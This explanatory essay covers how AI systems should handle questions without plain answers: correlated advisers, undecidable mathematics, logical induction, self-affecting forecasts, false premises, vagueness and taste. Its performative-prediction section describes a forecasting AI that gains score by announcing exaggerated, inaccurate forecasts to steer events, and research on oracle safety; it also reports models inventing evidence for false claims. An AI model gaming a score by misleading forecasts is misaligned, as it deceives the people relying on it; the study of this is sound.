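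Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, ask what a user should conclude from the votes alone. If K independent advisers are each right with probability p, a unanimous answer is right with probability:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᴷ)

If five advisers are each right 70% of the time, err independently, and all give the same answer to a question with two equally likely answers, the probability that they are right is 98.6%. If the five are copies of one model that always answer alike, the user sees the same five votes, but the probability is still 70%, as it would be with one adviser.

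Disagreement can therefore be reassuring. Among 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost always right, yet at least two advisers dissent in about 61% of cases. If 20 advisers with this accuracy hardly ever disagreed on hard questions, their judgments would probably not be independent.

To estimate how much evidence a panel provides, Hossain and colleagues use a standard formula for the number of independent judges that n judges with an average error correlation of r are worth:

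n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The ten judges made from open models are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and the three leading models to about 1.4. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that adding judges can never raise this number above 1/r, where r is the correlation between judges. For the leading models, r is 0.56, so the limit is about 1.8.

Correlation between advisers' errors, on its own, only slows the improvement in a majority's accuracy as more advisers join. The correlation does more harm when something the advisers share, such as a popular myth in their training text, makes each of them more likely to be wrong than right about a question. Adding advisers then makes the majority more likely to choose the wrong answer.

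A more varied panel isn't always more accurate. Hossain and colleagues added five open models to a panel of six leading ones, which made it equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But the larger panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, while the three leading models from different companies reached 93.3% without the open models. Those models' errors differed from the leading models' errors, but there were many more of them.

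By Bayes's rule, agreement supports a claim to the extent that the agreement would have been less likely if the claim were false. Suppose two models both answer that a town received its charter in 1248. Two independent mistakes would rarely produce the same wrong year, so the agreement seems to be strong evidence for the date. But if both models learned the date from the same web page, they would agree whether or not the page was right. Their agreement is stronger evidence if one learned it from a copy of the town's own records and the other from a bishop's register, because two medieval clerks would have had to make the same mistake for both models to be wrong.

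## Questions beyond proof and questions about the answer itself

A reasoner settles a conjecture in pure mathematics by calculation and proof, not by records or experiments, and it can fail to reach an answer for several reasons. Perhaps nobody has found the proof yet. The axioms may be too weak to prove or refute the statement, in which case mathematicians call it independent of them. The question may belong to a class where every question has an answer but no single program can answer them all. Or the question may be about the reasoner's own reply, so that replying changes which reply is right.

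### The Riemann hypothesis before and after its proof

Until November 2026 the Riemann hypothesis was the most famous unanswered question in mathematics. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected the spacing of the prime numbers to the zeta function. He conjectured that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all the inputs at which this function equals zero lie on a single line. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that, if he was right, the number of primes strays from the usual estimate as little as it can. By 2021 Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian had checked trillions of these zeros by computer and found every one on the line.

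Trillions of examples are strong evidence but not proof, because there are infinitely many zeros. A standard estimate of the number of primes below x is too high for every x that anyone has checked directly, but J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that the true number exceeds the estimate infinitely often. This probably first happens near 10³¹⁶, which is far too high to check by direct counting.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Two Lean organizations certified it a day later after running several independent checkers, according to their statement quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann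 Hypothesis* (2026). Nobody could read the whole proof. But according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, programmers have written versions of Lean's checker in different languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

The result surprised few mathematicians, who had widely assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The timing was surprising, since some forecasters had expected the problem to stand until 2035, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, and a month before the result the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested that people and AI might solve it by 2050. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* counts it as the latest of hundreds of long-standing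 problems that mathematicians have solved with AI since September.

A machine asked about the hypothesis in October 2026 should have answered "probably true, but unproved", and by December it should have answered "true", although the zeros were the same in both months. A model whose training text ends before November will still call the question open unless it looks up the news, and so will be wrong about the state of mathematics even if its credence in the hypothesis was sensible.

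### Questions that no single program can answer

It is possible to write a program that searches for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis and stops if it finds one. We now know that this program would run forever, but it took 167 years to find out. A general method for telling whether a program ever stops would have settled the matter much sooner. The task of finding such a method is known as the halting problem, and Alan Turing's work of 1936 showed that it has no solution. The usual proof is short:

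1. Suppose a program H takes the text of any program, together with an input, and always correctly outputs "stops" or "runs forever".
2. Use H to write another program, D. Given the text of a program, D runs H to find out what that program does when its input is its own text. D then does the opposite: if H outputs "stops", D goes into an endless loop, and if H outputs "runs forever", D stops.
3. Run D on its own text. If H outputs "stops" for this case, D runs forever. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops. H is wrong either way, so no such program exists.

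The proof rules out a single method that works for every program and input, but it doesn't identify any particular case that is unanswerable. For any one program and input, either "stops" or "runs forever" is correct, so there is a trivial program that just prints the correct answer, even if nobody knows which answer that is. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge finished working out which of Turing's idealized machines with five internal states stop when they start on a blank tape. Of those that stop, the slowest takes 47,176,870 steps. The collaborators needed many different methods, and Turing's result implies that no finite collection of methods will work for machines of every size.

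A program can still avoid being wrong about whether other programs halt if it may also output "don't know". Suppose H never errs, and D does the opposite of whatever H predicts about it but stops if H outputs "don't know". H cannot output "stops" or "runs forever" about D, because either answer would be false. So H must output "don't know" or run forever itself. A computer that works in zeros and ones can therefore stay accurate on a question it cannot decide, if its designers don't force it to answer yes or no.

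### Gödel's first theorem

The halting problem also limits what axioms can prove. Suppose some set of axioms proved every truth about which programs stop, and no falsehoods. A program could then answer any halting question by listing all the proofs until it reached the relevant one. Since no program can do this, every such set of axioms misses some truths. Kurt Gödel had reached a similar conclusion in 1931 by a method that produces a specific example:

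1. Choose axioms for whole-number arithmetic that a program can list and that don't contradict each other.
2. Give every formula and every proof a code number. Whether a given number codes a proof of a given formula is then a question of arithmetic, and the axioms can settle each such case by calculation.
3. Construct a formula G that the axioms prove equivalent to "no number codes a proof of G". G doesn't contain its own code number. It contains a recipe for calculating that number, much as a program can print its own text.
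4. Suppose the axioms proved G. Some number would code that proof, and the axioms could verify this by calculation, which would refute G. The axioms would then contradict each other, which step 1 rules out. So they don't prove G.
5. It follows that no number codes a proof of G. But G is equivalent to exactly this, so G is true.

The axioms don't refute G either, so G is independent of them. To prove this, Gödel needed a slightly stronger assumption than consistency. J. Barkley Rosser showed in 1936 that consistency is enough if G is replaced with a more complicated formula. Adding G as a new axiom doesn't solve the problem, because the larger set of axioms has an unprovable formula of its own. Gödel's second theorem is that consistent axioms of this kind cannot prove their own consistency.

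Mathematicians have found other examples that look less contrived than G. In 1944 Reuben Goodstein proved that certain sequences of whole numbers always reach zero. The one that starts at 4 continues with 26, 41, 60 and 83, and the number of steps it takes to reach zero has more than 121 million digits. In 1982 Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that Goodstein's result cannot be proved from the usual axioms of arithmetic. Goodstein's own proof used stronger axioms. A claim that a statement is unprovable therefore needs to specify which axioms are meant.

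### Whether people can see truths that machines cannot

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961) that Gödel's theorem shows the mind is not a machine. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). If they are right, some objective truths are open to people and closed to any computer, however advanced. In outline:

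1. Suppose that a mathematician can prove exactly the same arithmetical statements as some machine M.
2. If M is consistent, it cannot prove its Gödel formula G.
3. The mathematician can see that G is true.
4. So she can do something M cannot, which contradicts the supposition. The same goes for any other machine.

The third step is the weak one, as Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960 in reply to an earlier version of the argument. Gödel's theorem establishes that G is true *if* M is consistent, and M can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, she has to know that M is consistent. Since M matches her own mathematical ability, she would have to know that her own mathematical beliefs never lead to a contradiction. Gottlob Frege thought his axioms for arithmetic were sound until Bertrand Russell sent him a contradiction derived from them in 1902. She might also be equivalent to a machine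 without knowing which one, and then she couldn't write down the formula she is supposed to recognize as true.

Penrose's second argument tries to avoid this difficulty by having the mathematician consider what would follow if she were M, relying on her confidence that her own reasoning is sound. David Chalmers answered in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995) that this confidence is itself the problem, because any reasoner that is certain of its own soundness and can reason about its own beliefs in enough detail runs into a contradiction, whether or not it is a machine.

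C. H. Whiteley gave a shorter reply to Lucas in 1962. Consider the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself, so the sentence is true, and everyone except Lucas can consistently say so. Nobody would conclude that the rest of us have a mental power that Lucas lacks. Similarly, an outsider with good reason to trust a system can accept that system's Gödel formula, and the outsider could be another machine.

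### The continuum hypothesis

Cantor proved that no list contains every real number, so there are more real numbers than whole numbers, although both collections are infinite. The continuum hypothesis is that no collection of real numbers has a size between these two. In 1938 Gödel proved that the standard axioms of set theory, known as ZFC, cannot refute the hypothesis, by describing a sparse universe of sets in which it holds. In 1963 Paul Cohen proved that the axioms cannot prove it either, by inventing a way to add real numbers to a universe of sets until the hypothesis fails. Both results assume that ZFC is consistent.

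Most mathematicians think Gödel's formula G is definitely either true or false, even though the axioms don't decide it. If G were false, some number would code a proof of it, and a computer checking each number in turn would eventually find it. Similarly, if the Riemann hypothesis were false, a calculation could reveal a zero off the critical line. A proof that ZFC can neither prove nor refute the Riemann hypothesis would therefore show that it is true. The continuum hypothesis is different, because no calculation could confirm a counterexample, which would be an infinite set of real numbers larger than the set of integers but smaller than the set of all real numbers.

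Gödel believed the continuum hypothesis has a truth value anyway. In *What Is Cantor's Continuum Problem?* (1947) he treated sets as a definite reality that ZFC describes incompletely, and he hoped mathematicians would find new axioms and accept them because of their fruitful consequences. The search has not settled the question. Hugh Woodin, one of its leaders, argued around 2001 that the hypothesis is false and later favoured an approach that would make it true.

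In *The Set-Theoretic Multiverse* (2012), Joel David Hamkins rejects the search for an axiom that would settle the continuum hypothesis. He thinks there are many universes of sets and that the hypothesis is true in some and false in others, much as Euclid's parallel postulate holds in some geometries but not others. Mathematicians already know in detail how to get from one kind of universe to the other, and Hamkins regards this knowledge as the answer. He expects them to reject any axiom that settles the question, because they have worked for decades in universes where that axiom would be false.

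Solomon Feferman reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. He thought the idea of *all* collections of whole numbers is too vague to give the question a definite meaning. Georg Kreisel had pointed to a result that seems to show the opposite. If "all" means literally every collection, the hypothesis is either true in every universe that satisfies the axioms or false in every one, though we can't tell which. But this will only persuade someone who already thinks "all" has one definite meaning here, which Feferman denied.

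A machine can report that ZFC, if consistent, neither proves nor refutes the continuum hypothesis, and this answer is objective in every sense. If the machine answers "true" or "false", it goes beyond what mathematicians have established. Answering "It has no truth value" also takes a side, though it may sound more cautious, because Gödel held that the hypothesis is either true or false.

### Credences as prices

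A machine might still have a reasonable credence in such a statement, but the probability rules require a credence of 1 in everything that is provable, which no limited reasoner can achieve. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces this requirement with one that a program can meet. It deals with uncertainty that thinking alone can reduce. In one of its examples, the credence that the tenth digit of √10 is a 7 starts at 10% and falls to 0 as one works out the digits, whereas the credence that a ten-sided die will land on 7 stays at 10% however long one thinks about it.

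"Logical Induction" treats credences as prices in a market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents is a credence of 0.75. Every day a slow process publishes some newly proved theorems, the reasoner posts its prices, and traders buy and sell at those prices. The traders are programs whose computing time on day n can grow no faster than some fixed power of n.

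A trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. The possible losses and gains on a given day are those that result from valuing the trader's shares in each way consistent with the theorems published so far. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no such trader exploits.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 100, the trader has risked about $50 by then, and it gains 50 cents on every share it buys afterwards. An inductor must therefore raise the price. This resembles the Dutch book argument, but one sure loss is not enough to show that the reasoner is irrational. To show that, a trader must find its opportunities efficiently and keep profiting without end, so the reasoner can make some mistakes as long as it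 learns from them.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can meet this standard, and that several other good properties follow from it. Every price converges, because if one kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. In the limit, the prices obey the rules of probability, with provable sentences at $1 and disprovable ones at $0. The inductor's prices also reflect patterns long before the proofs are available. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them. If no efficient method predicts the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows.

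Neither the continuum hypothesis nor its negation can be proved in ZFC, so shares in them will never pay out in a market that relies on ZFC. Their prices are still constrained. Suppose a share in the hypothesis costs 20 cents and a share in its negation costs 30. A trader can buy ten of each for $5. It is a theorem that one of the two is true, so the 20 shares are worth $10 in every case that remains open. An inductor that kept offering such prices would lose without limit, so the sum of the two prices must approach $1.

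The price can't sink to zero either. If it did, a trader could buy one share when the price fell below 1/2, another below 1/4, another below 1/8, and so on. The trader would spend less than $1 in total but accumulate shares without limit, and no theorem would ever rule out that each is worth $1. The same strategy applied to the negation keeps the price away from $1. So the credence in any independent statement settles strictly between 0 and 1.

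The credence an inductor settles on depends on how it is built, so one might end at 0.3 and another at 0.6 without either breaking the rules. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), the announcement by the institute where Garrabrant and colleagues worked, calls such credences "subjective probabilities". They are objective in that wishes don't affect them, and any two inductors eventually agree about everything the axioms decide. But two inductors can differ on the continuum hypothesis, and we can't choose between their credences by accuracy because there will never be a proof to compare them with. Choosing an inductor is like choosing a reference machine for Solomonoff's prior, except that further observations could eventually correct a poor choice of machine, while further theorems of ZFC won't correct a credence in the continuum hypothesis.

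The guarantees also mostly concern the long run. The known algorithm is far too slow to use, and it may give poor credences for a very long time before it improves. It also cannot have every property one might want. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method whose beliefs become consistent in the limit can always become certain of a true generalization as it sees more and more of the instances, even if it eventually sees them all.

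### The liar

Gödel's formula G is about provability. A similar sentence about truth leads to a contradiction. If "This sentence is false" is true, then it is false, and if it is false, then it is true. Alfred Tarski turned this paradox, known as the liar, into a theorem in the 1930s. Suppose a language has a word "true" that applies to its own sentences and works as expected, so that "snow is white" is true exactly when snow is white. Gödel's method gives a sentence L that is equivalent to "L is not true". Then L is true exactly when L is not true, which is a contradiction. A consistent theory with ordinary logic and enough arithmetic therefore cannot define truth for its own language. Tarski instead defined truth for one language in a second, richer one. Truth for the second language has to be defined in a third, and so on.

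Saul Kripke objected in *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (1975) that people don't speak in numbered languages. Suppose John Dean claims that everything Richard Nixon said about Watergate is false, and Nixon claims the same about Dean. Each claim would have to belong to a higher language than the other, which is impossible. Kripke instead used a single language and left some sentences without a truth value. His method first assigns truth values to sentences that don't mention truth, such as "snow is white". It then makes "'Snow is white' is true" true as well, and continues, following Kleene's three-valued rules, until no more sentences gain a value. The liar sentence never receives one, and neither does "This sentence is true", because its truth depends only on itself.

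But if the liar sentence has no truth value, then it is not true. The variant "This sentence is not true" states exactly that about itself, so it seems to be true after all. Kripke accepted that saying the liar is not true requires a richer language, so he had not fully escaped Tarski's hierarchy.

The liar paradox has a version for degrees of belief. A reasoner that always knows its own credences exactly has no stable credence in the sentence "My credence in this sentence is below 0.5". If its credence is below 0.5, the reasoner can tell that the sentence is true, so its credence should be 1. If its credence is 0.5 or more, the reasoner can tell that the sentence is false, so its credence should be 0.

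Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and colleagues (2013), in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, avoid this by making the reasoner's self-knowledge slightly imprecise. For any sentence φ and any fractions a and b, their reflection principle is:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

A reasoner with a credence of 0.5 in the paradoxical sentence is certain that this credence lies between 0.49 and 0.51, and even between 0.4999 and 0.5001, but it never has to be certain that the credence is exactly 0.5. It can therefore remain unsure whether its credence is just below 0.5. Being unsure of that is the same as being unsure of the sentence, so 0.5 is stable. Christiano and colleagues proved that credences with this property exist, but their proof doesn't give a program for calculating them.

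A logical inductor does provide a program. Its version of the sentence is "Today's price of this share is below 50 cents". If traders could switch abruptly from buying below 50 cents to selling at 50 cents or above, no price would balance the market. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change smoothly with the price. A trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 then has to do neither at some price in between. If the market prices a new version of the sentence every day, the prices approach 50 cents. Unlike the ordinary liar sentence, each of these sentences is either true or false, and anyone can find out which by checking that day's price.

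This credence is consistent but not very accurate. If p is below 0.5, the sentence is true and the Brier score is (1 − p)², which is more than 0.25. If p is 0.5 or above, the sentence is false and the score is p², which is at least 0.25. No credence can therefore score better than 0.25, which is what someone would get by answering 0.5 to every question without thinking. More evidence or computing power would not help, because the poor score comes from how the sentence's truth depends on the answer.

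### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Published forecasts can create the same kind of dependence. If enough people hear that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. The sociologist Robert Merton used this example in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved that if the public's reaction changes smoothly with the forecast, at least one forecast will still be correct after people have reacted to it. Some economists had concluded that public forecasts of human behaviour could be right only by luck.

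There may be more than one. Suppose a bill passes if at least two of three legislators vote for it, and they follow the forecasts closely. When a respected AI system announces a probability p that the bill will pass, each legislator independently votes for it with probability p. The chance that it passes is then 3p² − 2p³:

| Announced probability | Resulting chance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.16 |
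| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 1 |

An announced chance p is accurate if it equals the resulting chance, so 3p² − 2p³ = p, which has the solutions 0, 0.5 and 1. The system could know everything about the legislators and still have three accurate forecasts to choose from. If it announces 0, the bill fails, and if it announces 1, the bill passes. Both forecasts would be accurate, so the choice between them has to depend on something else, such as a preference about the bill or an arbitrary feature of the program.

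The system's history could also determine what it ends up believing. Suppose it announces a forecast of 0.6, sees that such bills pass 65% of the time, and corrects its next forecast to match. If it keeps correcting this way, its forecasts go from 0.65 to 0.72, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.97, and approach 1. If it had started at 0.4, the same process would have taken it toward 0. Each correction is a reasonable response to the data, but two systems that start on opposite sides of 0.5 end up with opposite beliefs that are both right.

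Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied such corrections in *Performative Prediction*. One of their examples is a bank that charges people higher interest because it predicts they will default, which makes them more likely to default. They call a model stable if it is the best one for the data that its own predictions produce. They proved that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model if people react weakly enough. For a probability forecast scored with the Brier score, "weakly enough" means that raising the forecast by one percentage point always changes the true chance by less than one point. The legislators react too strongly to meet this condition, since near 0.5 one extra point in the forecast raises the chance by about 1.5 points.

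Rewarding a forecaster for accuracy can make this problem worse. The Brier score gives honest forecasters the best expected score only if the forecast doesn't affect the event. In the bill example, forecasts of 0 and 1 both get a perfect score of 0, while the equally accurate forecast of 0.5 gets 0.25. A system trained on this score would learn to prefer forecasts that make the legislators predictable.

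It might even learn to give inaccurate forecasts. Suppose a charity appeal reaches its target with probability 0.4 + 0.4p when a forecaster announces p. The only accurate announcement is 2/3, which has an expected Brier score of 0.222. Announcing 1 instead raises the chance of success to 0.8 and improves the expected score to 0.200, since lower scores are better. The exaggerated forecast encourages donors, which makes the outcome more predictable, and this improves the score by more than the exaggeration worsens it.

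*Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules* (Caspar Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that the forecasts with the best expected score generally differ from what the forecaster believes will happen after publication. In the paper's simulations, the difference was often more than 5 to 10 percentage points. For yes-or-no questions, other scoring rules can bring the best-scoring forecast as close as one likes to an accurate one, if there is a known limit on how strongly the forecast affects the event. With three or more possible outcomes, no scoring rule can do this in general. A forecaster that treats the public's reaction as fixed when it looks for a better forecast has no incentive to exaggerate, but if several forecasts are accurate, it could settle on any of them.

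Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke suggested a different remedy in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). A random device occasionally hides the system's forecast from everyone until the event is over, and the system earns a score only on those occasions. Since nobody reads the forecasts that count, the system gains nothing by influencing people. But the system then forecasts what would happen if nobody saw its forecast. For the bill, it might correctly forecast 0.7, but publishing that number would make it wrong, because the legislators would respond and raise the chance to 0.78.

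## Questions with false premises, vague terms or no agreed standard

Some everyday questions have no plain answer because they leave out a detail, assume something false or use a word with no sharp boundary. Others ask for a judgement about taste or morals without naming a standard. Knowing more about the world would not help answer most of these questions, so "I don't know" is a misleading reply. It is usually better to point out the problem and then answer as much of the question as possible.

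### Missing details

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who has a prescription for 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give. The answer depends on the dog's weight, which the owner hasn't mentioned.

A machine shouldn't replace missing information with its best estimate, even if its credences are sensible. Suppose it thinks the dog is equally likely to weigh 5 kilograms or 35. The average is 20 kilograms, which gives a dose of 100 milligrams. That is four times what the small dog needs and little more than half of what the large one needs. The machine should instead ask what the dog weighs and tell the owner that the dose in milligrams is 5 times the weight in kilograms, which is correct for every dog with this prescription.

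Sometimes the missing detail doesn't affect the answer. If the owner asked whether 5 grams was the right dose, the machine could say no without knowing the dog's weight, because that dose would suit only a dog that weighed a tonne. Before asking for more information, a machine should check whether the plausible possibilities lead to different answers.

Models that control robots rarely ask for clarification when an instruction is ambiguous. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six models on 6,069 instructions, each paired with an image. When an instruction mentioned an object that wasn't there, the models held back 41.3% of the time. When it was unclear which object the instruction meant, they held back only 2.6% of the time. Some of these guesses may be harmless, since it hardly matters which of two identical cups a robot fetches.

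### False premises

"Is the present king of France bald?" has no good yes-or-no answer, because France is a republic. Bertrand Russell discussed the corresponding statement in *On Denoting* (1905). He analysed "The present king of France is bald" as a combination of three claims:

1. France has at least one king.
2. France has at most one king.
3. Whoever is king of France is bald.

The first claim is false, so the whole statement is false. "The present king of France is not bald" is also false if it means that France has exactly one king and he isn't bald, but it is true if it means that the three claims aren't all true. Russell could therefore keep bivalence.

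P. F. Strawson objected in *On Referring* (1950) that someone who says "The king of France is bald" presupposes that there is a king, rather than asserting it. In his view, when a presupposition fails, the question of whether the statement is true or false doesn't arise. He argued that hardly anyone who heard the statement made in earnest would reply "That's false"; they would say that France has no king. But he later accepted that some similar statements do sound false, such as "The king of France visited the exhibition yesterday", perhaps because we can imagine checking the list of visitors.

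On Russell's theory, a machine should have a credence near 0 that France has a king and he is bald, and near 1 that this combined claim is false. On Strawson's, it should have a credence near 0 that either "he is bald" or "he is not bald" is true. Neither theory supports a credence of, say, 0.4 on the grounds that 40% of men his age are bald. Both support replying that France has had no king since 1848.

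Language models often accept false premises. When Kirichenko and colleagues asked one small model when George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*, it replied that he began the book in 1938 and finished it in 1939. It should have replied that Mark Twain wrote the book and published it in 1876.

A model's confidence in its answer is a poor indicator of whether the question has a false premise. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) used real questions from Reddit, about a quarter of which had false premises. Detectors based on five models' confidence in their answers scored between 0.50 and 0.58 at identifying these questions, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Asking a model directly whether the premise was sound helped only moderately. One model gave an average soundness score of 0.93 to questions with sound premises and 0.84 to those with false ones.

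Models also accept a false claim more readily when the user sounds more certain of it. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 claims into requests at five levels of strength, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations that supports the claim. They tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Averaged over the five levels, these models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims. At the strongest level, the range was 37% to 70%. The strongest requests are a slightly unfair test of belief, because a person can write a persuasive article for a claim they reject. But the models also sometimes invented evidence, and a request for an article does not justify that.

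The models in that test date from 2025. Developers differ greatly in how well they have handled the problem. Arena, a website that compares AI models, reports results on 100 nonsense questions that use real technical terms. Across 88 combinations of model and settings, the share of questions that a model clearly rejected ranged from 2% to 91%. Anthropic's models took the top 11 places. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first but was also one of the three models that graded the answers, so its exact score should be treated with some caution. More reasoning did not reliably help. Models can also challenge premises too readily. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) finds that unreliable checking of premises makes answers to ordinary questions worse.

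### Vague terms

The ancient paradox of the heap starts from two premises that most people accept:

1. A pile of 10,000 grains of sand is a heap.
2. Taking one grain away from a heap always leaves a heap.
3. So, after 9,999 removals, a single grain is a heap.

Suppose a pile of up to 50 grains is clearly not a heap, a pile of 150 or more clearly is, and anything in between is borderline. A machine that has counted 100 grains in a pile has all the relevant information about it. What credence should the machine assign to the claim that the pile is a heap?

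Timothy Williamson argues in *Vagueness* (1994) that there is a sharp boundary between heaps and non-heaps, but nobody can know where it is. The second premise is then false, because at some point removing one grain turns a heap into something else. The boundary depends on how people use the word, and slightly different usage would have moved it, so someone who guessed it correctly would be right by luck. If the smallest heap is equally likely to have any number of grains from 51 to 150, the credence that 100 grains are a heap is 50/100, or 0.5. This account keeps bivalence and the ordinary rules of probability, but many philosophers find it hard to believe that our loose use of "heap" could fix an exact number.

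Kit Fine, in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975), considers all the acceptable ways of making a vague word precise. On his method, called supervaluation, a statement is true if it is true on every one of them, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. "100 grains are a heap" is neither true nor false, because some acceptable boundaries lie below 100 and others above. "100 grains either are a heap or are not" is true, because it holds wherever the boundary is. The second premise of the paradox is false, because every acceptable way of making "heap" precise puts a boundary somewhere. Oddly, "some number of grains is the smallest heap" is therefore true, although it is not true of any particular number.

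The same method works for words that turn out to mix two ideas. *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* asks whether people before Newton used "heavier than" to mean having more mass or having more weight. If two hammers lie on the same table, the two senses agree on which is heavier. But a 2-kilogram hammer on the Moon has more mass than a 1-kilogram hammer on Earth and weighs about a third as much, so "the first is heavier" is true if "heavier" means more mass and false if it means more weight.

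A machine that thinks a statement is neither true nor false can have a credence near 0 in the statement and in its negation. The philosopher Hartry Field has defended a view of this kind, on which the two credences need not add up to 1. But supervaluation doesn't force this result. Williams, in *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth*, describes a "cloud" of acceptable interpretations that draw a vague term's boundaries in different places, none of which is the uniquely intended one. A machine could spread its credence evenly over the cloud and arrive at a credence of 0.5 in the statement.

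On a third theory, truth comes in degrees. "This is a heap" might be true to degree 0 for 50 grains, 0.5 for 100 and 1 for 150, rising by 0.01 with each grain. Each application of the second premise is then almost true, because removing one grain makes little difference, but the small losses of truth add up. *Degrees of belief, expected and actual* (Keefe 2016) examines Nicholas J. J. Smith's version, in which a credence is an expected degree of truth. If a pile is hidden and equally likely to contain 100 or 150 grains, the credence that it is a heap is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75.

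For the pile of 100 grains, the theories recommend these credences:

| Theory | It is a heap | It is not a heap | It is or it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden boundary | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Supervaluation, following Field | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Degrees of truth | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last row follows Kleene's rule for "or", which conflicts with the rules of probability.

Schiffer (2003), in *The things we mean*, separates two kinds of partial belief. Ordinary partial belief should follow the rules of probability, but the kind that vagueness produces should not. Suppose Tom is borderline bald and borderline thin, the two are unrelated, and we believe each to degree 0.5. Multiplying gives 0.25 for "Tom is bald and thin". Schiffer thinks 0.5 is more natural, because the two borderline cases are not like two coins that both have to land heads.

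These theories are hard to tell apart by how people talk. According to Wright (2006), as people go through a series of borderline cases, their opinion weakens and then the opposite opinion gets stronger. They don't fall silent or agree that there is no fact. A language model that learned from their writing might therefore give "yes" and "no" equal probability for 100 grains. The formula of Hofweber and colleagues would then assign the model a credence of 0.5, just as it would if the model had no information about the number of grains.

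A machine can give a good answer without choosing a theory, by reporting that the pile has 100 grains and is a borderline case of a heap. The number is accurate and anyone can check it. If a law taxed heaps, somebody would have to pick a boundary, and the machine could then apply it.

### Taste

Jaynes called it "vague" to say that Beethoven's music has a better sustained quality than Berlioz's, and he withheld the statement from his robot. He hoped to relax this ban once he had developed his theory, and referred to a later chapter on how firmly a robot holds its probabilities. For example, a robot that has tossed a coin thousands of times and found it fair should hardly change its probability of 0.5 after ten heads, whereas a robot that knows nothing about the coin should change it a lot. This distinction is useful, but it doesn't supply a standard for judging music, which a robot could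 lack even if it knew every note that both composers wrote.

Suppose Ann thinks that Beethoven's music is better sustained and Bob thinks that it isn't. They seem to disagree, yet perhaps neither has made a mistake. Max Kölbel discusses this possibility in *Faultless Disagreement* (2004). The argument against it is simple:

1. Ann believes that Beethoven's music is better sustained, and Bob believes that it isn't.
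2. Either it is or it isn't.
3. Believing something untrue is a mistake.
4. So Ann or Bob has made a mistake.

Ann and Bob can both be right if each is talking about their own standard, so that Ann means "better sustained by my standard" and Bob means "not better sustained by mine". But then they don't disagree, any more than two people do when one says "I'm hungry" and the other says "I'm not".

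Kölbel instead changes the third premise. On his view, Ann and Bob have opposite attitudes to the same claim, but whether the claim is true depends on a perspective. A belief is a mistake only if it is untrue from the believer's own perspective. This preserves the disagreement, but a critic can reply that it makes the disagreement pointless, because neither person has any reason to change their mind.

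In *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014), John MacFarlane makes the truth of a claim depend on the standard of whoever is assessing it. This differs most clearly from Kölbel's view when tastes change. Someone might say as a child that fish sticks are delicious, then dislike them as an adult. On MacFarlane's account, the adult should now take the claim back as untrue, although the child had every reason to make it. On a view that always uses the speaker's standard at the time, the claim was true and the adult has nothing to take back.

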